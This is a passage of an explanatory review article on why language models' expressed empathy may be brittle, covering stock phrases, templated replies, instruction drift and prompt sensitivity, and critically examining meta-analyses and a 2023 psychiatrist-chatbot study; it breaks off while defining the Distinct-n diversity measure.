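# Why the empathy of language models is brittle: stock phrases, missed instructions and sensitivity to prompts

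## What is empathy in a language model, and what would make it brittle?

Large language models are computer programs that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many people now tell a chatbot about a death, a break-up or a bad month at work, and it usually answers warmly. Readers who compare such answers with answers from humans mostly rate the model's as more empathic. Yet the models reuse a handful of comforting sentences, repeat the same sequence of moves, stray from their instructions as a conversation goes on, and give different replies when someone rewords the request. Whether that makes their empathy brittle depends on what empathy can mean in a program and what would count as breaking it.

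### How a language model produces a reply

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The software around the model picks one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used this method to answer short messages about emotional events with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Their software chose only among the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and it limited each reply to 50 tokens. Because the choice is random, the same message can get different replies, though probable wordings come up far more often than improbable ones.

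A prompt is the text that a model receives. Chatbot developers usually put standing instructions in one part of it, the system prompt, which users normally don't see. Bollepally and colleagues used the system prompt to give the model the role of a medical assistant and ask it for one or two sentences. At every turn, the software sends the model the system prompt and the conversation so far. An instruction therefore remains in the prompt as the conversation grows, up to the model's length limit, but makes up a smaller share of the text. Instruction drift is the weakening of an instruction's effect as the conversation gets longer.

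A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and later training stages turn it into an assistant. One of these later stages, preference training, directly affects tone. In the standard method, as described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a second model learns to predict which replies human raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score well on those predictions. Some developers let another AI do the rating. If raters like a sentence such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this", the training makes that sentence more probable, whatever their reason for liking it. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that changing or reordering a few words in a prompt can alter the answer. Prompt sensitivity is the size of that effect.

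### What researchers mean by empathy

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of empathy. In *Empathy* (2014), Cuff, Brown and colleagues collected 43 definitions. Hall and Schwartz, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reviewed more than 400 research articles from 2001 to 2017 and found so much variation that they wonder whether researchers should keep using the word.

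Most discussions separate cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. People can have one without much of the other. Cuff and colleagues cite research in which autistic people often had trouble with cognitive empathy but had average levels of affective empathy, while psychopathic people showed the opposite pattern.

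The other person sees neither ability directly. Barrett-Lennard (1981), in *The empathy cycle*, split an empathic exchange into three phases: the listener resonates inwardly with the speaker, the listener tries to convey understanding, and the speaker takes it in or does not. Barrett-Lennard thought there could be "considerable slippage" between the phases, and expected measures of different phases to agree moderately at best.

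Whether a language model has the inner phase of empathy is disputed, so research on comforting replies measures only expressed and perceived empathy. Expressed empathy is the understanding and care that the words of a reply show, whatever its writer feels. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader or recipient rates the reply. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) call it "irrelevant" whether a chatbot has an inner mechanism for resonating with the user, and they ask users what they perceived instead. They also had a practical reason for this choice, since most empathy questionnaires ask the empathizer to agree or disagree with statements about themselves, and a program's answers would not be meaningful.

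Some other experiments do examine the inner side of empathy. Van Duijn and colleagues review studies that gave language models psychological tests, and tentatively suggest that the models show stronger cognitive than affective empathy. They caution that researchers had only superficially adapted the tests, which were made for humans. Bollepally and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify which of ten emotions a text described from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It was right 63.6% of the time, against 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words of the text. So the model does carry information about a writer's emotion, though only modestly more than the words alone provide. None of this shows whether models feel anything, and the Llama model is far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

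Scholars disagree about whether the empathy a language model expresses is really empathy. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that psychological theories mostly define empathy by the empathizer's capacity to share a feeling, take a perspective and want to help. Some scholars conclude that a program without emotions cannot truly empathize. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) reply in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* that this standard is stronger than the one health care typically uses. In health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, without having to share the feelings, and a chatbot could plausibly meet that definition. Their reply works only if a program can fairly be said to understand, which many of the same critics would deny. Brittleness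 can be studied without settling this dispute, because replies can get worse from one turn to the next whether or not the program truly empathizes.

Loose use of the word is a more immediate problem. Howcroft and colleagues counted the papers posted to a major preprint archive with "empathy" or a related adjective in the title or abstract, and found 2 in 2015 and 328 in 2025. Clear definitions were scarce early in that period. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 papers and found that 8 gave no definition, 10 left the reader to infer one, and 10 gave a vague one. Nineteen of the 48 measured empathy with a single label or rating that covered only its emotional side.

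Later work still shifts between meanings of empathy. Sorin, Brin and colleagues (2024) begin *Large Language Models and Empathy* by describing empathy as experiencing another's emotions within oneself, but conclude that models show elements of cognitive empathy. Bollepally and colleagues use "affective empathy" to mean generating an appropriate response, which requires no feeling and amounts to expressed empathy.

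Empathy is defined just as loosely in the ratings. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots with health workers, 14 of which used unvalidated measures. One asked raters "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", another asked about "empathy or bedside manner", and a third about compassion. Most of the raters were observers or people standing in for the patient. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that people apply different standards to the same text and give it very different scores. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) found that software trained on one empathy task transferred poorly to others, so the various notions of empathy are not interchangeable in practice.

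Such studies use scales of different lengths, so reviewers who combine them usually convert each result to a standardized mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If chatbot replies average 4 out of 5, human replies average 3, and the standard deviation is 1.25, the SMD is 0.8. The conversion lets reviewers compare results from five-point and ten-point scales, but it doesn't correct for differences in what the studies asked about, such as friendliness in one and understanding in another.

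### A constructed example

In this invented example, someone writes to a chatbot, "My dad died on Tuesday. He rang me that afternoon and I didn't pick up."

Generic phrasing is wording that would fit almost anyone in distress because it uses nothing the person said. An example is "I'm so sorry you're going through this. What you're feeling matters, and healing takes time. Please be gentle with yourself." A model could send the same reply to someone whose marriage had just ended.

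A reply can also use a stock line, a comforting sentence that recurs in nearly the same words from reply to reply. An example is the first sentence of "I understand your feelings. Losing a father is very painful, and I'm here if you want to talk." The mention of a father comes from the message.

A reply that takes up the missed call might run: "He rang on Tuesday, and you had every reason to think you could ring him back. That may be the part you keep going over. Would you like to talk about the call, or about him?" This reply would suit very few people other than the one who wrote. It is also risky, because the person may not be dwelling on the call and would then take the guess badly. A generic reply avoids this risk because it contains no guess. Psychologists call the match between such guesses and what the other person thinks and feels empathic accuracy, and they measure it by comparing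 the guess with the person's own account. Lahnala and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had never seen this method used in language-processing research.

Suppose the conversation continues after the reply with the stock line. The person writes that their father left a voicemail and they can't bring themselves to play it. The chatbot answers, "I understand your feelings," and adds that there is no rush to listen. When the person mentions that their sister wants them to speak at the funeral, it replies, "I understand your feelings. Speaking at a funeral can be daunting." When they write that they haven't slept since Tuesday, it replies, "I understand your feelings. Grief often disturbs sleep." Each answer is acceptable on its own and contains something specific. But the person has now read the same sentence four times, in response to guilt, dread, a family duty and exhaustion, so it no longer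 gives them any sign that what they wrote affected the reply.

A reader can spot generic phrasing from one message and one reply, but needs several replies, from one conversation or many, to spot a stock line. Spotting a template also takes several replies, plus a way to label what each sentence does for the person. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a widely used scheme with three labels: emotional reactions (warmth and concern), interpretations (showing an understanding of what the person is going through) and explorations (asking to learn more). Gueorguieva and colleagues use a finer scheme, which labels each identifiable empathic move in a text as one of ten tactics: expressing emotion, validating, paraphrasing, advising, informing, questioning, offering help, encouraging, disclosing a similar experience, and suggesting another way to see the situation.

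A template is a fixed order of tactics that recurs across replies even when the words differ. Gueorguieva and colleagues found one template in most of the model replies they studied. It often starts with an expression of emotion, alternates paraphrase with validation, and then moves on to advice and information. A reply about the missed call can follow it exactly: "I'm so sorry about your dad. He rang that afternoon and you didn't pick up, and anyone would keep going over that. You could write down what you would have said to him; many grieving people find that such a letter helps." A reply to someone who has lost a job can follow it too: "I'm sorry to hear about the job. You gave them eleven years and they told you by email, and it makes sense to be furious. You might ask for their reasons in writing; employers often agree to that."

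Both replies are specific, and after the opening they share almost no wording, but they use the same tactics in the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues give a similar real example, a model's reply to a person whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply mentions the game, the rage and the self-harm, but it still follows the template before offering six numbered tips.

### What would make it brittle

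A model's empathy is brittle if it is good under the conditions researchers tested but gets much worse when those conditions change slightly. Van Duijn and colleagues give a clear example from a related ability, working out what other people believe. In a classic test for children, a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard, his mother moves it to another while he is out, and the child has to say where the boy will look for it. Models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests like this, but their performance fell sharply after small alterations that changed the right answer, such as making the cupboard doors transparent.

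A fair test of brittleness uses a change that a competent human supporter would cope with, and ideally human supporters face the same change. Replies that are poor from the start don't show brittleness, and neither do replies that differ because the person has added something important.

Formulaic wording is stable almost by definition, and a reply that opens with "I understand your feelings" may consistently please raters who see only that reply. The weakness becomes apparent when someone reads several replies in a row, so the most obvious change to test is a longer conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, found that a tactic used in one reply reappeared in the next with a probability of 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, all models from 2023 or earlier, compared with 0.27 for human supporters.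 Longer conversations also give a model more chances to reply badly. In the 695 conversations that Suh and colleagues collected from 109 office workers, even one poor turn was associated with a substantially lower rating for the whole conversation.

Added instructions are another test. The developer of a bereavement chatbot might tell the model to ask one question per reply and give no advice. The model may follow these instructions for a few turns and then go back to giving advice. It may also apply them too rigidly, so that when a person asks directly how to begin a funeral speech, it responds with another question about how they feel.

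A length limit tests whether a model can still show empathy in a short reply. Sorin and colleagues list overly long replies among the limitations of the models they reviewed, mostly ChatGPT-3.5, and warn that length can inflate the impression of empathy. If some of a model's high rating comes from length, a two-sentence limit will remove that part. A stock phrase also takes up more of a short reply. In the constructed example, "I understand your feelings" would take up half of it.

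The last change is a reworded prompt. A developer who replaces "Reply with empathy" with "Be supportive" would expect much the same replies. Because tokens are chosen at random, replies differ even when the prompt stays the same. To test the effect of rewording, researchers therefore have to generate several replies under each wording and check whether replies differ more between the two wordings than within each one.

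## What have the systematic reviews found?

In a systematic review, researchers search for every study that meets rules they set beforehand and summarize what those studies found. Some also do a meta-analysis, which combines the results into one average. Four reviews from 2024 to 2026 cover the empathy of language models. Three include a meta-analysis, and in each the models' replies scored higher on average than replies written by humans. The warnings about repeated phrases and forgotten instructions come from the fourth review, which has no meta-analysis, and much less evidence supports them.

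### Where the warnings come from

Sorin and colleagues searched MEDLINE (a database of medical research), Google Scholar and three preprint archives (where researchers post papers before peer review), covering December 2022 to February 2024. They included full-length articles in English that evaluated empathy in a language model's output, and excluded those that tested only whether a model could recognize emotions or work out what people believe. Twelve studies qualified, all from 2023. All of them tested ChatGPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT, and six also tested other models, such as GPT-4 and versions of Meta's Llama.

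The twelve studies have little in common. One describes a single role-play in which ChatGPT played a patient so that emergency doctors could practise breaking bad news. In another, researchers gave two models 80 multiple-choice questions on communication and ethics from preparation material for the US medical licensing exam. A third measured how 400 situations changed the emotions that models reported. Only two had raters score replies from models and clinicians without knowing which were which, and one of those used just ten patient questions.

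Sorin and colleagues say they could not do a meta-analysis because all but one of the studies relied on subjective assessment. That can't be the whole reason, since other reviewers have pooled subjective ratings. The variety of tasks was probably a bigger obstacle, because results from an exam and a role-play can't be meaningfully averaged.

Their abstract lists five limitations: repetitive empathic phrases, difficulty following initial instructions, overly long replies, sensitivity to prompts, and scores that depend on who is judging. The full study-by-study list is in a supplementary table, but the main text links most of these problems to particular experiments. They cite two studies for repetition. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) built chatbots that played psychiatrists and patients, and Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with models trained specifically for emotional dialogue.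 They cite only Chen, Wu and colleagues for the difficulty following initial instructions. They cite Ayers and colleagues (2023), who compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on a public forum with those of physicians, for the overly long replies.

The main text does not attribute prompt sensitivity to any study. The nearest evidence is three studies in which researchers improved ChatGPT's performance by changing its input. Belkhir and Sadat (2023), for example, tried new prompts and a separate program that identifies emotions, and the accuracy of the emotion labels rose from 28.64% to 39.55%. These results show that the input matters, but they don't show that trivial rewording causes unwanted changes, which is what would make a model brittle.

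The same team had already warned of repetition and forgetting in a first version of the review, *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2023), posted in August 2023. That version drew only on MEDLINE and covered seven studies. It attributed repetition to the same two experiments and forgetting to the same one. The wider search added five studies, but the main text of the final review cites no further case of either problem and gives no figure for how often the chatbots repeated themselves or lost an instruction. Readers of the abstract could easily take these limitations for findings across twelve studies, when they are observations from one or two.

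### How large the advantage in ratings is

In their 2025 meta-analysis, Howcroft and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether chatbots or health workers come across as more empathic. They searched seven databases up to November 2024, along with trial registries and Google Scholar. They included studies that compared a language model with human health workers using real patients or messages that real patients had written, and excluded scripted chatbots and invented scenarios. Of 987 records, 15 studies qualified, 14 of them from 2024. The humans included surgeons, oncologists, nurses, psychotherapists and staff who handle complaints. Fourteen studies tested a version of GPT, and a few of these also tested Claude, Gemini Pro, Le Chat or the Chinese model ERNIE Bot. The remaining study tested only Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for medical questions.

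In 13 of the 15 studies, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans. Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies, but not the same 13. They left out a study of cancer questions in which chatbots did better, because it had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same material and would have counted twice, and they kept one study in which doctors did better.

The pooled standardized mean difference was 0.87 in favour of the chatbots, a large effect by the usual conventions. Howcroft and colleagues translate this into a 73% chance that a randomly chosen chatbot reply would rate higher than a randomly chosen human one, or a difference of roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

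The 95% confidence interval for the average advantage across studies runs from 0.54 to 1.20, well above zero. It does not show how much the advantage varies from one setting to another. Even if every study were measuring the same true difference, the results would vary by chance, because each study has a limited number of replies and raters. The second figure, I², estimates the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. Howcroft and colleagues found an I² of 97%, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences between the studies, such as the type of question, the model, the raters or the humans the model was compared with.

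The individual results range from −0.99, which clearly favoured dermatologists, to 2.08, for replies to patients' complaints. I² does not measure this spread, because it is a proportion. Results varied considerably even among the nine GPT-4 studies, which all favoured the model and averaged 1.03. Howcroft and colleagues report a variance of 0.19 between these studies, which implies that the true difference in another study of the same kind could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to about two. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with an interval that included zero. The gap between the two models could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

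How empathy was measured may account for some of the spread. In the only study with a validated measure, Maida and colleagues (2024) used the Consultation and Relational Empathy scale, which has ten questions and a total score from 10 to 50. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists, a standardized difference of only 0.15 and the smallest advantage for a chatbot in the pool. A better scale may shrink the advantage, but one study isn't enough to establish that, and this one also differed from most of the others in its model and in its raters, who were people with multiple sclerosis.

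Both studies that favoured humans came from dermatology. Reynolds and colleagues (2024) found that physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathic than ChatGPT-3.5's. Raters without medical training also favoured the dermatologists, but the difference was not significant. Li and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in live chats. Clinicians used more of them overall than Med-PaLM 2, although the model expressed compassion more often. Li and colleagues suggested that the model fell short because nobody had told it to be empathic. That can't fully explain the result, because the other studies did not ask for empathy either, according to Howcroft and colleagues.

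The dermatologists may also have done better because they were replying to their own patients, with access to their records. This was true of the clinicians in only two of the 15 studies. In the study by Reynolds and colleagues the difference was −0.99, and in the one by Small and colleagues (2024), which used messages to internal medicine clinics, GPT-4 had an advantage of 0.48. Both results are below the pooled average. Two studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but human replies plausibly improve when the writer knows the patient. Most of the other studies used one-off exchanges, several of them from Reddit, where strangers answer health questions for free.

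None of the raters in the 15 studies was the patient who had asked the question, and clinicians and patients can rate empathy differently, as Howcroft and colleagues point out. They judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. In 14 studies the raters did not know whether a human or a chatbot had written the reply, so a preference for or against machines is unlikely to explain the result, although real patients will often know which one wrote it.

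### Two reviews from 2026

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to March 2025. It accepted any outcome related to communication, including clarity, satisfaction and trust. Ten studies qualified, and eight of them measured empathy or compassion. Six of the ten were also in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, so the two reviews are far from independent. Richter and colleagues did not register their plan in advance, and they judged the studies' quality without a standard tool for assessing bias.

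Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found a standardized mean difference of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60), with an I² of 73%. This large advantage is hard to reconcile with other figures for the same studies. Howcroft and colleagues had calculated differences of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for three of them. In the fourth, by Yan and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT-3.5 and gastroenterologists scored almost the same for empathy, averaging 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5. The simple average of the four differences is about 0.6. Richter and colleagues evidently used different effect sizes, and they say they had to estimate missing measures of spread in some cases, so their result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

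Yan and colleagues report the result most relevant to brittleness. Some questions in their study came from consultations in which patient and physician had exchanged several messages. On these, raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the physicians, although the two scored similarly overall. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may miss emotional cues that develop over several turns. The comparison is close to a fair test, since the physicians faced the same change from single questions to conversations and handled it better. But the result comes from one subset of one study, on inflammatory bowel disease, with a model from the ChatGPT-3.5 generation. The raters also scored empathy rather than repetition, so the result does not show that stock phrases caused the lower ratings.

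The fourth review, *AI-generated empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, 2026), goes beyond medicine and covers 23 studies of how people perceive empathy from AI. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, which summarizes psychological research for teachers, researchers most often collected replies from humans and a model to short descriptions of someone in need of support, then asked a separate group to rate how empathic each reply seemed. In other studies, participants rated their own exchanges with an AI. The models' replies were rated higher even than those of people trained to give support, such as crisis-line responders.

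The article by Ong and colleagues is a narrative review, which discusses studies without pooling their results. A short companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, does pool them. In it, Gueorguieva and colleagues, including Ong, report a Hedges' g of 0.54 from 19 effect sizes, each from one comparison. Hedges' g is a standardized mean difference with a small correction for studies with few participants. A g of 0.54 corresponds to about a 65% chance that a random AI reply would rate higher than a random human one.

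This advantage is smaller than the 73% in health care, and the comparison group may explain part of the gap. Richter and colleagues note that physicians often sent concise, blunt biomedical answers, whereas many participants in psychology experiments write their replies specifically to support someone. The two estimates are also not far apart statistically, since 0.54 is the lower end of the interval that Howcroft and colleagues calculated.

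The companion paper also examines how people respond to labels saying who wrote a reply. According to the APS column, people find a reply less empathic when they believe it comes from an AI. But Richter and colleagues describe four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), with 556 participants in total, in which participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of expert humans even when they knew the source. Howcroft and colleagues, however, cite a study of online emotional support in which the advantage disappeared once users learned that AI had helped write the replies.

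Ong and colleagues warn that many of the studies are short and don't much resemble a long relationship. They also found that few researchers had examined whether culture, loneliness or well-being changes the results. All the reviews are also limited because models change faster than researchers can review them. The studies that Sorin, Howcroft, Richter and their colleagues collected cover models only up to GPT-4's generation. Howcroft and colleagues noted in 2025 that published studies had not yet compared GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 with health workers. We therefore can't tell from the pooled figures how large the advantage is for the models people use now, or whether those models still repeat themselves and forget instructions.

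### Why replies can rate highly and still be repetitive

The high ratings are compatible with the complaints about repetition because a rating usually applies to a single reply, where a stock line does not show. Suppose a chatbot answers a hundred people and opens every answer with "I'm so sorry you're going through this." If a hundred raters read one answer each, they may all find the opening kind and give high scores, since none of them sees it repeated as a regular user would.

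The published studies are close to this example. Howcroft and colleagues describe 13 of their 15 studies as assessments of one-off interactions, and Richter and colleagues found no study with repeated interaction or a longer follow-up. Small panels often scored replies to between 50 and 200 questions, so some raters may well have noticed familiar sentences. But they used the questionnaire to rate how empathic each reply was, and it had no place to record repetition. Any repetition they noticed would also have been across replies to different patients, so no individual patient would have seen it.

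Gueorguieva and colleagues measured empathy ratings and the use of a template in the same replies. Human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, against 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.14 for Llama 3.1 and 4.20 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The standardized differences were between 0.37 and 0.45, somewhat below the pooled estimates. Most of the model replies followed the single template that the team had identified. So the high ratings and the formulaic writing occur in the same models, and careless raters do not explain the combination.

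The stock phrases may raise the models' empathy ratings. Richter and colleagues suggest that sentences such as "I can imagine this is difficult" probably contributed to the models' lead over physicians, though none of the figures they pooled isolates the effect of such phrases. Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that models do well because they have learned a template that people like. If so, raters are rewarding a habit in single replies that becomes repetitive over many.

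The psychologist Mark Thornton offers a related explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He compares a model's replies to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight at a livestock fair, which is closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Learning from millions of human messages "wears off the sharp edges" of individual responses. This would explain why the replies are rated highly on average, since clumsy or cold ones become rare, and why they sound alike, since unusual ones disappear too. The comparison is loose, because a model picks likely words rather than averaging finished messages, and there is no single correct way to comfort someone.

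The pooled ratings are therefore not evidence against the reports of repetition. They also don't show whether repetition does any harm, because a study of single replies can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation.

The table sorts the evidence in three of the reviews into counts (someone tallied the problem), ratings (people scored replies) and remarks (the reviewers or the original researchers mention the problem without a figure). It omits Ong and colleagues' meta-analysis, which accompanies their review and addresses only how people rate replies and how labels affect those ratings.

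| Failure | Sorin and colleagues | Howcroft and colleagues | Richter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated stock phrases | Remark, from two experiments | Not reported | Not reported as a failure; a remark that such phrases probably raise ratings |
| Fixed order of tactics | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Forgotten instructions | Remark, from one experiment | Not reported | Not reported |
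| Excessive length | Remark, from one study | Ratings: limiting length lowered perceived empathy in two studies | Count of words in one study; remark that long replies can overwhelm some readers |
| Sensitivity to prompts | Remark, with no study named in the main text | Remark that a model may have fallen short because its prompt did not ask for empathy | Not reported |
| Weaker replies in conversation | Remark, from one experiment, that chatbots asked fewer in-depth questions than physicians | Not reported | Ratings, from a subset of one study |

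## Which experiments lie behind the warnings about repetition and forgetting?

Both experiments behind the warnings about stock phrases and forgotten instructions tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. Neither team set out to measure repetition or counted how often it happened. They noticed it when they read the chatbots' replies to make sense of the scores.

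### A psychiatrist chatbot in three versions

In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make ChatGPT interview people about depression as a psychiatrist would. Seven psychiatrists helped set the goals, which were to cover the key symptoms, follow up answers in depth, and show enough empathy for people to speak freely. The team rewrote only the system prompt, and psychiatrists criticised each version.

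The first prompt told the model to play a psychiatrist and hold a diagnostic conversation based on DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. The chatbot asked about almost every symptom in one message, which could overwhelm a patient, and gave a diagnosis in fewer than five turns.

The second prompt added a checklist of topics, including sleep, appetite, energy and suicidal thoughts, and an instruction to ask one question at a time. The chatbot worked through the list mechanically, offering no support and moving on regardless of what the person had said. The psychiatrists also criticized the lack of follow-up questions. If someone feels down, they said, the chatbot should ask how long this has lasted before it turns to the next symptom.

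In the third prompt, Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot to act as an "empathetic and kind" psychiatrist who asks in-depth questions and uses various empathic strategies. They included example questions about the duration, causes and signs of a symptom, and example strategies such as understanding, support and encouragement. They found that without these examples, the questions stayed superficial and the chatbot's only show of empathy was a stock line, "thank you very much for your answer". Once the examples were included, they considered the prompt finished.

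### How 14 volunteers rated it

The team recruited 14 volunteers aged 18 to 31 through online advertisements. The team calls them depression patients, but on a standard questionnaire four had no depression, three had mild depression, four moderate and three severe. Each volunteer talked to four chatbots in random order and scored them from 1 to 4. One chatbot used the full third prompt, one used it without the empathy instructions, and one used it without the checklist. The fourth was an older kind of model trained on dialogues about diagnosing depression.

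| Chatbot | Empathy | Engagement | Expertise | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 3.36 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| No empathy instructions | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| No checklist | 3.43 | 2.86 | 3.71 | 3.28 |
| Older trained model | 2.71 | 2.64 | 3.29 | 3.14 |

Chen and colleagues had expected the full prompt to do best, but it came second on empathy and last on everything else. When they read the transcripts to find out why, they saw that this chatbot often said "I understand your feelings" several times in one conversation. (The conversations were probably in Chinese, the language of the team's word lists, so the English phrase is likely a translation.) The researchers thought the repetition made the chatbot seem to rely on pre-written templates and lack real understanding of the patient's problems. They also describe doctor chatbots that said "Okay, I understand" before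 each new question and, in rare cases, asked about the same symptom twice.

The explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it after seeing the scores. They do not report how often the other chatbots used the phrase, or that any volunteer complained about it. Volunteers did find the chatbot without empathy instructions more engaging, and they wrote it answers about a fifth longer. But removing the checklist also raised engagement, from 2.50 to 2.86, even though the empathy instructions stayed in, so the number of instructions may have been part of the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may also help explain why the full-prompt chatbot asked about 59% of the relevant topics, against 66% for the one without empathy instructions.

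The volunteers' high empathy score for the full prompt also fits poorly with the explanation. If the stock line made the chatbot seem not to understand, the empathy rating should have been lower, yet it was only 0.07 below the best. Repetition may instead make a conversation tedious while each reply still seems kind. Separate scores for empathy and engagement can show this difference, which a single overall rating would hide.

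One transcript is enough to show that the repetition happens, but fourteen people are too few to rank chatbots with similar scores. With 14 people, an average of 3.43 is a total of 48 points and 3.36 is 47, so the best empathy score would have tied with the full prompt's if one person had given one point less. The total engagement scores for the full prompt and the prompt without empathy instructions differ by ten points. That gap would be statistically significant in a standard test only if the differences between each person's two scores had a standard deviation below about 1.24. Chen and colleagues report neither a test nor the individual scores. Comparing four chatbots on four scales also gives 24 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance alone.

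*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) offers a rough guide to what such samples can detect, using data from several large rating experiments to simulate smaller ones. In the most common design at one major language-processing conference, three people rate each of 100 texts. With typical variation between raters and texts, that design is likely to miss a real difference smaller than about a fifth of the scale. The ten-point gap in engagement is about a quarter of the scale, and the one-point gap in empathy is about a fortieth. The designs differ, so the threshold doesn't transfer exactly, but the empathy gap is far below it.

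It is also unclear which scores were averaged. After the last conversation, volunteers were asked on the website to adjust their ratings so that no two chatbots had the same score on any scale. Four different whole numbers from 1 to 4 add up to 10, so the averages should too, but the published empathy averages add up to 12.5. Either they are based on ratings from before the adjustment, or many volunteers did not follow the rule.

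An apparent error in the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper could lead a reader to the opposite conclusion about empathy instructions. In the main text and in a list in the appendix, D2 is the chatbot without empathy instructions and D3 is the one without the checklist. The appendix table of prompts swaps the two, so the D2 prompt asks for empathy and has no checklist, while the D3 prompt has the checklist and doesn't ask for empathy. If the table were right, the chatbot with the best empathy score would be one that hadn't been told to be empathic.

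The chatbots' behaviour suggests that the table is wrong. D3 used a range of empathic strategies, while D2 only offered suggestions. D2 also covered 66% of the topics and D3 only 38%, as one would expect if D2 had the checklist.

### The chatbot that lost its instructions

The forgetting occurred in a different chatbot, which Chen and colleagues built to play a depressed patient, a role medical schools currently hire actors for. Its first prompt listed the patient's symptoms and told the model to mention one per turn. Psychiatrists found it unlike a real patient because it was too calm, polite and cooperative, and described symptoms in the language of the diagnostic manual. The team then added instructions to speak vaguely and colloquially, show changes of mood and resist the doctor's questions.

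The new instructions had a clear effect only in the first few rounds of a conversation. The team therefore had the software add a short reminder to the end of the doctor's latest message, without the doctor seeing it. The reminder listed the main points, such as colloquial language, mood swings and brief answers. It did not stay in the conversation history, so reminders did not accumulate. The method relies on the team's view that the end of a prompt influences ChatGPT's reply most. They report that with the reminders, the patient stayed colloquial and resistant later in the conversation too.

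That report rests on the team's own reading. They do not say at which turn the instructions lapsed or in how many conversations. Eleven psychiatrists who had not worked on the prompts compared two patient chatbots and scored the revised one higher for realism (2.21 against 1.93 out of 4) and for its way of speaking (2.21 against 1.57). But the revised chatbot had both the new instructions and the reminders, and nobody rated the new instructions alone, so the scores can't be used to tell how much the reminders contributed.

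The revised chatbot was also less accurate. Of the symptoms it reported, 18% were not on its list, up from 15%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heavy emphasis on style and resistance may have led ChatGPT to "forget" what was wrong with the patient.

The psychiatrist chatbots did break one instruction. All three prompts told the model to ask one question at a time, but the chatbots averaged 1.6 questions per turn with the full prompt, 1.9 without the empathy instructions and 1.22 without the checklist. These averages cover whole conversations, so they don't show whether the chatbots followed the instruction less over time or never fully followed it.

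### Varied words in a repeated pattern

*Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with older systems trained specifically for emotional conversation. In one test, ChatGPT received two worked examples and then replied to conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 exchanges in which crowdworkers talked about emotional events.

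ChatGPT's replies were longer and more specific than those of the older systems. But Zhao and colleagues noticed that it often restated the user's emotion before adding anything else, which they thought could bore people. This is a simple template rather than a stock phrase, and they don't say how many replies followed it.

ChatGPT nevertheless scored far above the older systems on the usual measure of variety, Distinct-n. The measure comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to stop chatbots from answering nearly everything with "I don't know". In one of their tests, four stock sentences made up 32% of all the replies. Researchers usually calculate the measure as:

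Distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences ÷ total number of n-word sequences

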